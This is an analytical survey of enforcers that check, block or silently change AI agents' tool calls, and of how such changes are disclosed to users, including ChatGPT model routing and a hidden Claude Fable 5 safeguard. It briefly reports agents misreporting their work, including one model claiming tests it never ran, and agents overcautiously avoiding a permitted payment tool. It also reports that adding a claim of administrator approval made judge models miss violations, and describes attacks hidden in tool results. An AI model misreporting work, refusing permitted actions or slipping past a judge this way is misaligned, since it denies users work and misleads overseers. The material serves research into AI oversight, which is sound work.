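Language-model agents can respond to an enforcer within a single run, without training, but they often respond badly. Anand and colleagues found that blocked agents repeated the same call or tried other forbidden calls until they used up their budget. In tests of five models, *LEANGUARD* (2026) compared a bare refusal with one that included feedback. With feedback, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the number of refused actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 34 to 48.

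Training can change an agent's habits more permanently, though not always in the intended way. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) trained language-model agents to prefer runs that complied with a policy, using runs recorded with and without a gate. The effect on the agents' use of each tool depended on whether the compliant runs included legitimate uses of it.

| Tool | Legitimate uses in the compliant training runs | Calls per 100 test runs before training | After training |
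|---|---|---|---|
| Create a file | 81 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Send money | 0 | 24.4 | 2.2 |

The figures count only legitimate calls to create files and allowed calls to send money. The agents had seen payments only in runs that the training marked as bad, so they learned to avoid the payment tool almost entirely, even when the policy allowed it. The few successful payments in the training tasks couldn't correct this, because the gate refused them under one of its rules.

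To learn when a payment is acceptable, an agent has to see both permitted and forbidden ones. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* suggests that even this may not be enough. When the researchers capped the bad examples for each tool at twice the number of its legitimate uses, the agents completed more tasks, but the gains were mainly in office work. The agents still solved none of the travel tasks that required changing anything, such as making a booking.

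## Language-model agents whose tool calls are checked and changed

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads the conversation and writes a tool call, such as `cancel_reservation("RES123")`. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model writes its next step. An enforcer sits between the model and that software. AgentSpec, by Wang and colleagues, lets the enforcer intervene at three points: before a tool runs, after the tool returns a result, and when the agent declares its task finished.

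A language-model agent learns about the world only from the text it gets back from its tool calls, so its enforcer controls both the call that reaches the tool and the text that reaches the agent. A robot that proposes to go east can observe that it moved north instead, but an agent whose email was dropped by the enforcer can find this out only from the returned text.

### Checks that raised task success

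In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that an agent serving customers of a simulated airline completed more tasks when a check refused some of its tool calls. The airline's policy forbids some cancellations, depending on the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown, but the cancellation tool accepts any existing reservation. If the agent overlooks a rule, the tool cancels the booking without an error, and the agent may report success. In 78% of the failed runs, the database ended up wrong without any tool error.

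Reddy and colleagues added four short programs that compare a proposed tool call with the database and either allow it or reject it with a reason. One checks whether the customer may cancel. The others cover baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent hasn't read. If a program rejects the call, the agent receives the reason instead of the tool's result and can try something else.

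The researchers used GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive model, to run each of 50 tasks five times with the checks and five times without. They then repeated the experiment with new random seeds and 15 runs per task.

| Runs | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, all 50 tasks | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Repeat experiment, all 50 tasks | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| Original, the 26 tasks where a check rejected a call | 13.8% | 33.1% |
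| Original, the other 24 tasks | 46.7% | 51.7% |

The small gain in the last row could be chance, so most of the improvement came from tasks in which the checks intervened. A forbidden cancellation would have made such a task impossible to complete correctly, whereas refusing it left the agent a chance to do so. The agent still failed two-thirds of these tasks.

The cancellation check accounted for nearly all of the benefit. All 161 of its rejections were correct, compared with only 5% of another check's. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that experiment was run only once. The checks added little in a retail setting, where the tools themselves reject forbidden requests.

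### AgentSpec: a trigger, a condition and a response

An AgentSpec rule specifies an event, the conditions to check when it occurs, and a response. In one rule for a household robot, the event is "pour" and the condition is that the target isn't on a list of things that may get wet. The enforcer lets the robot water a houseplant but stops it before it pours water onto a laptop.

Of AgentSpec's four responses, only the predefined action lets the enforcer determine what happens next. For example, under one rule for a self-driving car, the enforcer checks for a vehicle less than 10 metres ahead whenever the car's surroundings change. If there is one, the enforcer resets the distances the car keeps when following and overtaking. When a rule calls for self-examination, the model receives a message about the violation and plans its own correction.

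Asking a person can correct an overcautious rule. Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of these. The researchers, acting as the user, judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

How much AgentSpec reduces task completion depends largely on who writes its rules. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a competing system, reports a test of AgentSpec with rules generated by a language model. In a simulated household, the agent completed 33.6% of its tasks, compared with 85.1% for a standard agent with no enforcer. In Wang and colleagues' own test of AgentSpec, which used handwritten rules and a different set of household tasks, completion fell by only about four percentage points.

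### Soteria: checking the plan before the first call

Soteria, the system that He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe, takes two kinds of rule. A tool contract covers a single call: a payment must be for a positive amount, for example, and must return a confirmation number. A policy specification covers the whole sequence of calls. One of the airline specifications amounts to this:

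Every call that cancels a reservation comes after a call that checked the same reservation and showed that none of its flights had been flown.

Specifications can also track where data came from. For instance, a refund amount must come from a reservation the agent has looked up, so the model can't invent it.

Before calling any tool, the agent writes its plan as a short program with branches. A theorem prover checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules, and the agent repairs the plan if the check fails. This helps with rules about what must happen later. For example, one specification requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and the prover can reject a plan that omits this step. But a prover cannot make the agent carry out its plan, so the agent could still stop after writing the file and never read it back.

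Soteria therefore also monitors the agent as it works. In its normal mode, the agent may depart from the plan, and the monitor blocks any call that would break a rule and returns the reason. A stricter mode permits only the calls that come next in the plan. He and colleagues trace a cancellation in this mode:

1. The agent looks up the reservation, as planned.
2. It tries to cancel immediately. The plan requires a check for flown flights first, so Soteria blocks the call and returns an error that lists the available actions.
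3. The agent makes the required checks and cancels the reservation, which completes the plan.
4. The agent calls another tool. Soteria suppresses the call silently.

The difference is plausibly because an error mid-plan helps the agent continue, while an error at the end might only prompt more unnecessary calls. But if the extra call was an email confirming the cancellation, the agent gets no sign that the customer never received it.

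He and colleagues tested the normal mode on 207 tasks with four models. Soteria broke no rules in any run. This was almost guaranteed, because the monitor enforced the same rules that the researchers used to count violations, and they corrected and added rules while auditing the results, so the effect on task success is more informative. Without an enforcer, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 64% of the airline tasks, but only 52% without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it completed 88%, all within the rules, at about two and a half times the cost per task. On long tasks involving files and documents, the same model completed 30.2% without an enforcer, but only 11.6% within the rules. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%.

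### TRIAD: asking the agent to rewrite its plan

Attackers can cause bad tool calls by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Refusing the whole task stops the attack but also abandons the user's legitimate request. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIAD, which is meant to stop the attack and still complete the request. A guard model checks the agent's plan and proposed call, then outputs "proceed", "refuse" or "update". With "update", it also outputs an explanation of the problem, and the agent writes a new plan, which the guard checks again. The guard never writes the new call itself. If the third check still results in "update", the run ends without the call.

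Sun and colleagues trained their guard on 5,288 recorded runs. They compared it with two other guards in the same feedback loop, using an agent based on Qwen3-32B and attacks hidden in tool results:

| Guard | Successful attacks | User tasks completed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Guard from another system, ToolSafe | 4.2% | 0.6% | 94.6% |
| TRIAD's guard before training | 4.8% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
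| TRIAD's guard after training | 6.1% | 61.6% | 13.9% |

All three guards stopped most attacks, but two did so mainly by making the agent refuse. A feedback loop therefore helps little unless the guard can identify which plans are worth repairing. The benefit also depends on the agent. GPT-5.1 resisted many of these attacks by itself, and with TRIAD its task completion rose only from 70.4% to 72.8%, while successful attacks fell from 27.4% to 11.4%.

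### Blocking is more common than editing

Coding agents often change a program before they understand it. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ECLoop, which postpones such changes. For example, before an agent edits a function, it may have to inspect the other code that uses that function. If it hasn't done so, ECLoop holds the edit and lists what is missing. On 500 software-repair tasks, ECLoop raised the success rate by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points across four combinations of model and agent software, and reduced the amount of text the models processed.

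ECLoop gives the agent a list of the missing evidence, and the agent decides whether to propose the edit again, revise it or do something else. An edit automaton would instead store the edit and release it later.

Another system, JevAct, from *Think Before You Act* (2026), discards a suspicious call and gives the agent temporary feedback. The table compares what these systems do with a call that fails a check.

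| System | What happens to the call | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Airline checks by Reddy and colleagues | blocked | the reason |
| AgentSpec | depends on the rule: stop, ask the user, run a predefined action or replan | when replanning, a message about the violation |
| Soteria, normal mode | blocked | the reason and the remaining plan |
| Soteria, strict mode, out of order | blocked | an error listing the available actions |
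| Soteria, strict mode, after the plan | dropped | nothing |
| TRIAD | blocked, and the agent may rewrite it | an explanation |
| ECLoop | postponed | a list of missing evidence |
| JevAct | discarded, and the agent may revise it | temporary feedback |

Only AgentSpec lets the enforcer execute an action of its own, and that action must be predefined. The other systems leave any rewriting to the agent, which usually has more information about the task than the enforcer.

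The arrangement needs a limit on retries, and some limits weaken the guarantee. JevAct allows two revisions of a call that changes data and then executes the next proposal without checking it. This prevents a mistaken check from blocking the agent indefinitely, but it also means that a forbidden call is executed on the third attempt if the agent keeps repeating it. ECLoop likewise holds actions only within a limited budget. The airline checks have a different gap, because the call goes ahead if one of them crashes.

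### When a model decides whether a rule is broken

Some rules, such as the ban on emailing personal data, need a fallible judge. Ray treats this judge as a function that gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 1, and the gate blocks the action if its score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer forbidden actions through but blocks more permitted ones.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, each tolerated miss rate has a lowest achievable rate of wrongful blocks for a given set of information. Going below that rate requires a more informative score or more context. The guarantee is therefore a chosen trade-off between misses and wrongful blocks.

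One way to choose the threshold is to score *n* known violations and take the *k*th lowest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1) × δ rounded down and δ is the tolerated miss rate. Suppose there are 17 known violations:

- If δ is 10%, then 18 × 0.10 = 1.8, so *k* is 1. The threshold is the lowest score among the known violations.
- If δ is 5%, then 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, so *k* is 0. No score qualifies, and the gate has to block everything.

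Ray encountered this problem when testing 23 judges on 97 harmless requests and 35 attack goals, using half of them to set the threshold. When the tolerated miss rate was 5%, every judge blocked everything. At 10%, a judge based on the model Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

Longer runs need far more data. To keep the chance of any miss in 20 actions below 10%, the simplest method is to set δ at 0.5% per action. With fewer than 199 known violations, the gate must then block every action.

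The method also assumes that future violations resemble the known ones, and attackers can try to make theirs look different. Ray added a short statement that an administrator had approved the action, and the Gemma judge's miss rate rose from 22.9% to 80.0% at a fixed threshold. In this test, 8 of the 11 judges missed clearly more violations, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

JevAct is designed to wrongly block fewer actions, even if it then misses more that it should block. Program code checks facts in the records, and a model answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. JevAct treats the answer as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less.

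A second check looks for agents that give up too early and pass the customer to a human. The designers switched it off for airline tasks because it flagged 26% of hand-offs in runs that otherwise succeeded. They kept it on for telephone support, where giving up early is a common failure. With the full system, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.7% of telephone-support tasks in all three attempts, up from 39.5%.

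### Ray's experiments with the gate switched on

Ray tested what happens when an agent keeps working after a block, because a judge's error rates on a fixed list don't show this. A small agent based on Qwen2.5 7B ran through 949 episodes of AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted attacks, under each of three conditions.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Share of user tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
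| None | 0% | 45 | 0.254 |
| Lighter gate, 7B judge | 12% | 30 | 0.243 |
| Stricter gate, 3B judge | 78% | 4 | 0.180 |

The stricter gate clearly reduced successful attacks, but it also greatly hindered the agent's work. In 560 of the episodes, the agent did office work and no attack succeeded, even without a gate. The stricter gate still blocked 85% of calls there, and task completion fell from 0.264 to 0.163. The lighter gate's overall effect on attacks could be due to chance.

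Another of Ray's tests suggests why the stricter gate blocked so much. Ray tested the judges on 123 pairs of identical calls, where one call followed a user's instruction and the other followed the same instruction from an untrusted source. The 3B judge gave both calls the same score in 108 pairs, while the 7B judge rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 116. If a judge can barely distinguish a user's request from an attacker's, it can stop attacks only by also blocking many legitimate calls.

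Ray then reran the 389 combinations of task and attack from the three groups in which attacks sometimes succeeded:

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded only without the gate | Attacks that succeeded only with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter | 29 | 22 |
| Stricter | 34 | 5 |

Ray attributes the attacks in the last column to the gate, because blocking a call can change what the agent does next and lead to another attack. Some of them may also be due to random variation, since the same 389 combinations without any gate produced 45 successful attacks in the original runs and 38 in the rerun.

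The gates in these experiments only allow or block calls, so the results can't show whether substituting another action would have let the agents complete more of the users' tasks.

### Why logs made without an enforcer are not enough

Before installing a gate, a firm can replay old logs to count the calls the gate would have blocked. An estimate of the gate's effect based on that count leaves out how the agent would respond to a blocked call, because the old logs contain none.

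Suppose two assistants have identical logs, in which each emails a confidential file to the wrong person and the run then ends. If a gate blocks the email, the first assistant stops, but the second tries to upload the file to a public website. The gate must therefore block one action for the first assistant and two for the second, even though their logs and the judge's scores are the same. Ray proves that no method using only such logs and scores can reliably work out how much a gate must interfere to keep runs safe, unless further assumptions rule out cases like this.

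A gate that remembers what it has blocked can do better than one that looks only at the current proposal. Ray works through a model in which the agent makes one further proposal after a block:

| First proposal | Chance that it is a violation | Chance that the next proposal is a violation, if the gate blocks the first |
|---|---|---|
| High risk score (40% of cases) | 80% | 60% |
| Low risk score (60% of cases) | 20% | 2% |

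The second proposal always gets the same low score, so a gate without memory can't distinguish a dangerous retry from a harmless one. When the risk of an unsafe run must be at most 5%, the best gate with memory wrongly blocks an average of 0.551 proposals per run, compared with 0.863 for the best gate that uses only the current score and step number, and 1.137 for one with a fixed threshold. The gate with memory does better because it blocks the second proposal only when the first had a high score.

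The practical remedy is to run the same tasks with the gate on and off. Ray recommends that developers also report whether the agent can detect that a call was blocked, since this may affect what it does next.

### Does it help to tell the agent?

Direct comparisons of silent edits, plain blocks and blocks with feedback are scarce. The nearest is an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in a text-based science game, where some mistakes end the game immediately. In one task, for example, the agent must select the thermometer before the object it wants to measure. The researchers played 60 episodes in each setting, using GPT-4.1 mini:

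| How the agent encounters the rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| No added rule | 45.7 |
| The rule is in its instructions | 40.6 |
| It gets a message when it breaks the rule | 51.4 |
| Forbidden actions are unavailable, and it gets the message | 54.4 |

Written instructions did little to change the violation rate. Messages alone improved the score, but some violations still occurred. Making the forbidden actions unavailable prevented all violations, with or without a message. Combining the two gave the highest score, although the three-point difference between the last two rows is small for 60 episodes.

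How well an agent follows feedback varies greatly with the task. Zhao and colleagues also found that an agent told the exact rule it had broken corrected itself within two retries in 35% of cases in the science game and 88% in a simulated online shop. In the LEANGUARD tests described earlier, feedback worked better than a bare refusal.

When feedback is given and how long it stays in the conversation may also matter. JevAct removes the rejected call and the feedback once the agent has responded. This keeps old feedback from piling up, but it leaves the agent with no record of the refusal, so it may propose the same call again later.

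None of these experiments tests silent substitution, as in the earlier example where the enforcer saves an email as a draft but reports it as sent. The agent would then plan its next steps as if the email had been sent.

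## A redirected email: silent edits and what users are told

Suppose a consultant asks an assistant to email a finished report to a client. The firm requires a reviewer to approve every report before it goes out, and nobody has reviewed this one. The enforcer replaces the client's address with the reviewer's and lets the email go. The email tool returns "Email sent", and the assistant tells the consultant, "I've sent the report to the client."

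The assistant isn't lying, because it proposed an email to the client and the tool reported success. But the consultant now wrongly believes the client has received it, and may phone the client about figures they have never seen or invoice them for work that hasn't arrived.

This differs from the feigned acceptance in the apple market, where the enforcer's reply becomes true if it later releases the held action. Here the email has already gone to the wrong person, and the client won't get the report unless somebody sends it again.

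### Who knows what

The result depends on who receives notice of the change.

| Who receives notice | Assistant's information | Consultant's information | Who can put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | the client has the report | the client has the report | the reviewer, if the email looks odd |
| The assistant | the reviewer has it | whatever the assistant passes on | the assistant, or the consultant if told |
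| The consultant | the client has it | the reviewer has it | the consultant |
| Only a log | the client has it | the client has it | whoever reads the log |

If nobody is notified, the reviewer gets an email that begins with the client's name. The reviewer may guess what happened, or may reply "Looks good to me". The assistant could then mistake that reply for the client's approval and start the next stage of the project.

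Most of the tool-call enforcers described earlier notify the agent, so it can change its plan. The consultant still relies on the assistant to pass this on, and models don't always report their work accurately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models, describes a case where the model claimed to have tested its work end to end when it had not.

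If the enforcer notifies only the consultant, the assistant keeps working from a false record. The next morning it may email the client to ask for comments on the report. The enforcer may well let that email through, because no report is attached.

A log lets an auditor reconstruct the events, but it doesn't help the consultant if the auditor reads it a month later.

### Why preservation doesn't settle the question

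The enforcer is sound here and preservation doesn't apply, as with the invoice email that was saved as a draft but reported as sent. Preservation restricts the enforcer in the runs where disclosure matters least. If the reviewer had already approved the report, for example, the strict test of preservation would have required the enforcer to send it to the client unchanged, and there would have been no edit to disclose.

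A looser test can permit undisclosed changes to valid runs. Suppose the firm treats all addresses at the client's office as equivalent. The enforcer could then send an approved report to the client's deputy instead of the client without violating preservation, although the consultant might care a great deal who receives it.

To make disclosure part of the policy, a firm has to record proposed actions and notices in the trace, along with executed actions. A trace of executed actions alone shows an email to the reviewer, but not whether the assistant proposed it. Once the trace includes all three, the firm can add a rule that no changed action may take effect until the enforcer has issued a notice to the user. The enforcer can guarantee this safety property because it issues the notice itself, but it can't guarantee that the user reads the notice.

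Checks on a tool's results can also expose a silent edit. Soteria, by He and colleagues, stops the run if a result breaks the tool's contract. A contract for the email tool could require the recipient in the result to match the recipient in the call. The redirected email would then stop the run, unless the enforcer had also altered the result.

### ChatGPT conversations that moved to another model

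Two companies have made comparable substitutions for large numbers of users. They changed which model answered, or how well it answered, instead of changing a tool call. Much like the consultant, the users had asked for one thing and received another.

Paying ChatGPT users could choose among several models. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

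Later that month, users complained that replies from GPT-4o, an older model with a devoted following, had changed. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had begun testing a system that could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch applied to single messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder noted that these topics went beyond the acute distress mentioned in the original announcement, and that a switch was obvious only if the user asked.

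Disclosure on request is weak because users have to suspect a switch before they ask about it. The answer can also mislead them if the system switches models message by message. A question such as "Which model are you?" isn't sensitive, so the user's chosen model may answer it and correctly name itself, even though a different model wrote the previous reply.

Nield writes in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that users could not turn the switching off. One user complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater".

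OpenAI had evidence that the replacement was safer. In October, its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that, in difficult conversations about mental health, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic. The same post confirmed, in a single clause, that the company had moved sensitive conversations to safer models.

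These figures don't cover messages that the system switched by mistake, and there may have been many. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and acknowledged that detecting such rare events means tolerating some false positives. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of all others. In a million messages, it would flag 90 correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly, so about 11 in 12 switches would be mistakes. Affected users are well placed to notice these mistakes, but only if they know about the switch.

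### How users responded

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from between August 2025 and March 2026. The campaign was mainly about OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, first in August 2025 and then permanently in February 2026. Of the posts that were clear enough to classify, 7.9% were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and other changes to how the model ran, while 15.3% were mainly about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

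About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing changes to it, and 29% of these appealed to users' rights or the legitimacy of the decision. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the same campaign, found that taking away users' choice helped turn individual complaints into protest, though it examined the removal of GPT-4o rather than the routing.

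Both studies suggest that people can object to losing a choice even when the replacement is better by clinical standards. But neither shows how common this reaction was. The posts in Wu's sample came from only 6,270 accounts, whose owners had chosen to use the campaign's hashtag, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users.

### A coding agent that began to report switches

A user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a similar complaint. On 12 February 2026, the user had selected GPT-5.3-Codex but noticed that the agent had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had answered. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) includes the log extract that shows this.

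Four days later, Matin (2026) added a notice to the Codex software in *add(core): safety check downgrade warning*. The program compares the model the user requested with the model the server reports. If they differ, it displays one warning for that turn, explains that a cybersecurity check caused the switch, and points the user to a process for getting verified access. Disclosing a substitution this way takes little work because the program only has to compare two names.

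### The Claude Fable 5 safeguard that users couldn't see

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, had one safeguard that comparing names wouldn't have exposed. In its launch post, Anthropic said it would send some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user every time. These requests concerned cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Anthropic expected these safeguards to affect fewer than 5% of sessions.

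The launch post didn't mention a fourth safeguard, for requests to help develop frontier language models. Anthropic described this one in the 319-page system card that it published with the model. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage, which stated that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic listed three ways to achieve this:

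- modifying the prompt that the model receives
- adding steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that shift the model's internal state
- fine-tuning a small number of the model's parameters

Some press coverage, such as *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), described this as a silent switch to a weaker model. But according to the original card, no switch would take place. The change was harder to detect because the answer came from the model the user had chosen.

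Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still be large. If they accounted for 0.1% of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of their requests. The share would be lower if they used the model more than average, as AI developers probably do.

The reaction was hostile, though many critics objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction. Fortune (2026) reported their view that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted Anthropic's right to use the visible filters, though it found them frustrating, but called the hidden safeguard the damaging part. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

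On 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible one.

| Topic of the request | At launch | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Opus 4.8 answers, and the user gets a notice | the same |
| Frontier language-model development | Fable 5 answers less effectively, without a notice | Opus 4.8 answers, and the user gets a notice |

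According to the revised card, dated 11 June, a developer who sends requests through Anthropic's main programming interface, rather than its own apps, gets a refusal with a category of reason. The developer can choose to have a weaker model answer instead, and the response then records the substitution.

OpenAI announced its routing several weeks before users complained, and Anthropic described its hidden safeguard on the day of the launch. But both companies said only that a substitution might happen, and neither told users when it had happened to a particular message. A general warning can cast doubt on every answer. Suppose Fable 5 gives an engineer poor advice about training a model. Rephrasing the question could help if the cause is an ordinary error, but the engineer should use another tool if the cause is the safeguard. Without a notice, the engineer can't tell which it is and may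 waste a day finding out.

### Reasons for silence, and replies to them

Anthropic's apology included a serious argument for hiding a safeguard, quoted in full in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic argued that people who can see when a safeguard responds can try different wordings until one gets through, so a visible safeguard has to withstand many attempts and takes time to build. A hidden safeguard, it said, can be narrower, so fewer honest users trigger it with harmless requests.

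Telling users may still be worthwhile despite the drawbacks. A user who knows about a false alarm can rephrase the request, complain or go elsewhere. Otherwise, they may rely on deliberately weakened work.

How much silence hinders an attacker also depends on what the attacker can observe. Suppose someone plants an instruction in a document, telling the assistant to send the report to an outside address. If the enforcer redirects the email, the attacker soon notices that nothing has arrived. The consultant has no such clue, so silence misleads the consultant for longer. The enforcer can notify the consultant without notifying the attacker. If the attacker is the user, such as someone who wants help with a cyberattack, the enforcer can't tell the user without telling the attacker, but it can still disclose that it changed the request without revealing which words triggered the change.

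Another reason for silence is to avoid interrupting people. If the enforcer asked the consultant to approve every small correction, the consultant would soon approve everything without reading it. But the enforcer can report a correction without asking for approval. One line at the end of the task, such as "The report has gone to the reviewer, not to the client", takes a few seconds to read. If such lines appear forty times a day, the firm learns that its rule or its assistant needs attention.

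A notice might do harm in a sensitive conversation, because someone in distress may feel rejected on learning that a safety system has stepped in. OpenAI didn't give this reason in its September and October posts, but it is plausible. However, it applies only to people who really are in distress, and in the earlier calculation they were a small minority of those the system switched. Even for them, OpenAI could word the notice gently or show a small label with the model's name.

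Developers may also worry that a learner will adapt to the notices. Withholding them does little to prevent this, because the learners described earlier adapted to changes in reward without any notice. If training rewards the assistant only when the client gets the report, redirected emails will earn no reward, whatever the tool returns. A developer who still wants to hide the notice from the assistant can show it directly to the consultant. The assistant's own message will then be wrong, so the notice has to appear next to it.

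Hidden changes to a model can also interfere with its work in unintended ways. Anthropic found that early prototypes of its hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase apparent distress.

### What published rules require

Claude's constitution and the Model Spec, which describe how Anthropic's and OpenAI's models should behave, both allow a model to decline a request without giving reasons. But a model that helps only in part should make this clear, and it shouldn't present deliberately weakened work as its best.

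These rules govern the model's conduct but don't cover an enforcer, which is a separate mechanism. The assistant in the email example followed them, since it did its best and reported what it knew. The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 exposed the same gap. Anthropic weakened the answers from outside the model, so the model didn't choose to hold anything back, but the user still received the kind of answer that the constitution tells the model not to give. To close the gap, a developer would have to apply the rule to everything between the user's request and the result.

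OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* gives more specific advice to developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. It tells them to compare each tool call with what the user is authorised to do, deny unauthorised calls and pause doubtful ones for human approval. They should also keep audit logs and block actions when no review is available. Silent replacement isn't among the recommended responses. The page also explains how users can appeal if OpenAI limits their access by mistake, which they can do only because an error code informs them of the limit.

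The European Union's AI Act sets duties on logging, information and human oversight, mainly for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 13 requires providers to give organisations that use the systems clear information about their capabilities and limits. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output and override or stop it. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems like the hiring and credit examples.

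An ordinary email assistant would usually not count as high-risk. Article 50 covers more systems, but it requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI, not that they learn about each changed action. If a high-risk system did redirect a message, a log entry would help it comply with Article 12. Article 14 is a better argument for telling somebody at the time, because a supervisor can't correct a mistaken redirect if the screen shows only "sent to the client".

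### Four ways to disclose a change

The firm could notify the consultant as soon as the enforcer redirects the email. It could also provide a receipt showing both the proposed and executed actions, send a notice later, or notify only an overseer.

| Design | Does the consultant find out in time? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the time | yes | interrupts work and alerts a dishonest user |
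| Receipt | yes, if the consultant reads it | people ignore long lists of receipts |
| Delayed notice | only if it arrives before the consultant relies on the email | the false belief lasts until then |
| Notice to an overseer only | no | depends on the overseer to act |

An immediate notice works best when the user is about to act on the result. It can also restore some of the choice that a silent edit takes away. OpenAI now displays a message when certain requests need extra safety checks. Users can wait or retry with a faster model, which OpenAI warns may be less capable. The enforcer that redirected the email could likewise ask the consultant whether to send the report to the reviewer or save it as a draft.

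A receipt takes more space but leaves less room for misunderstanding. For the redirected email, it might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | send the report to the client |
| Executed action | send the report to the reviewer |
| Reason | no approval on file |
| What happens next | the client gets the report only after approval |

The enforcer should produce the receipt, and ordinary software should display it, because an assistant that summarises it may leave out the important line. A receipt can also fail to reach the user when it passes through another company. For example, Anthropic's API records a switch to a weaker model in its response to the developer. If that developer runs a shop's chatbot, the shopper learns about the switch only if the shop chooses to display it.

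Delayed notice is useful when telling the user immediately would defeat the purpose of the edit. If the firm suspects the consultant of leaking reports, it may want to investigate before telling them. But an innocent consultant will still believe the client has the report, and if the contract requires delivery by five o'clock, a notice at six is too late. The firm can limit the damage by setting a deadline for the notice and having someone check whether the email was urgent.

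Notifying only an overseer suits the same investigation, but it makes the overseer responsible for the consequences of the edit. The overseer then has to know about the five o'clock deadline and be able to contact the client. The reviewer in the example may have neither that information nor the authority to contact the client, and may not even realise that the email was meant for somebody else.

Whichever design the firm chooses, the assistant and the consultant should normally get the same information at the same time. For example, if the consultant learns that the email was redirected and personally forwards the report to the client after approval, an assistant with the same record won't send a second copy.
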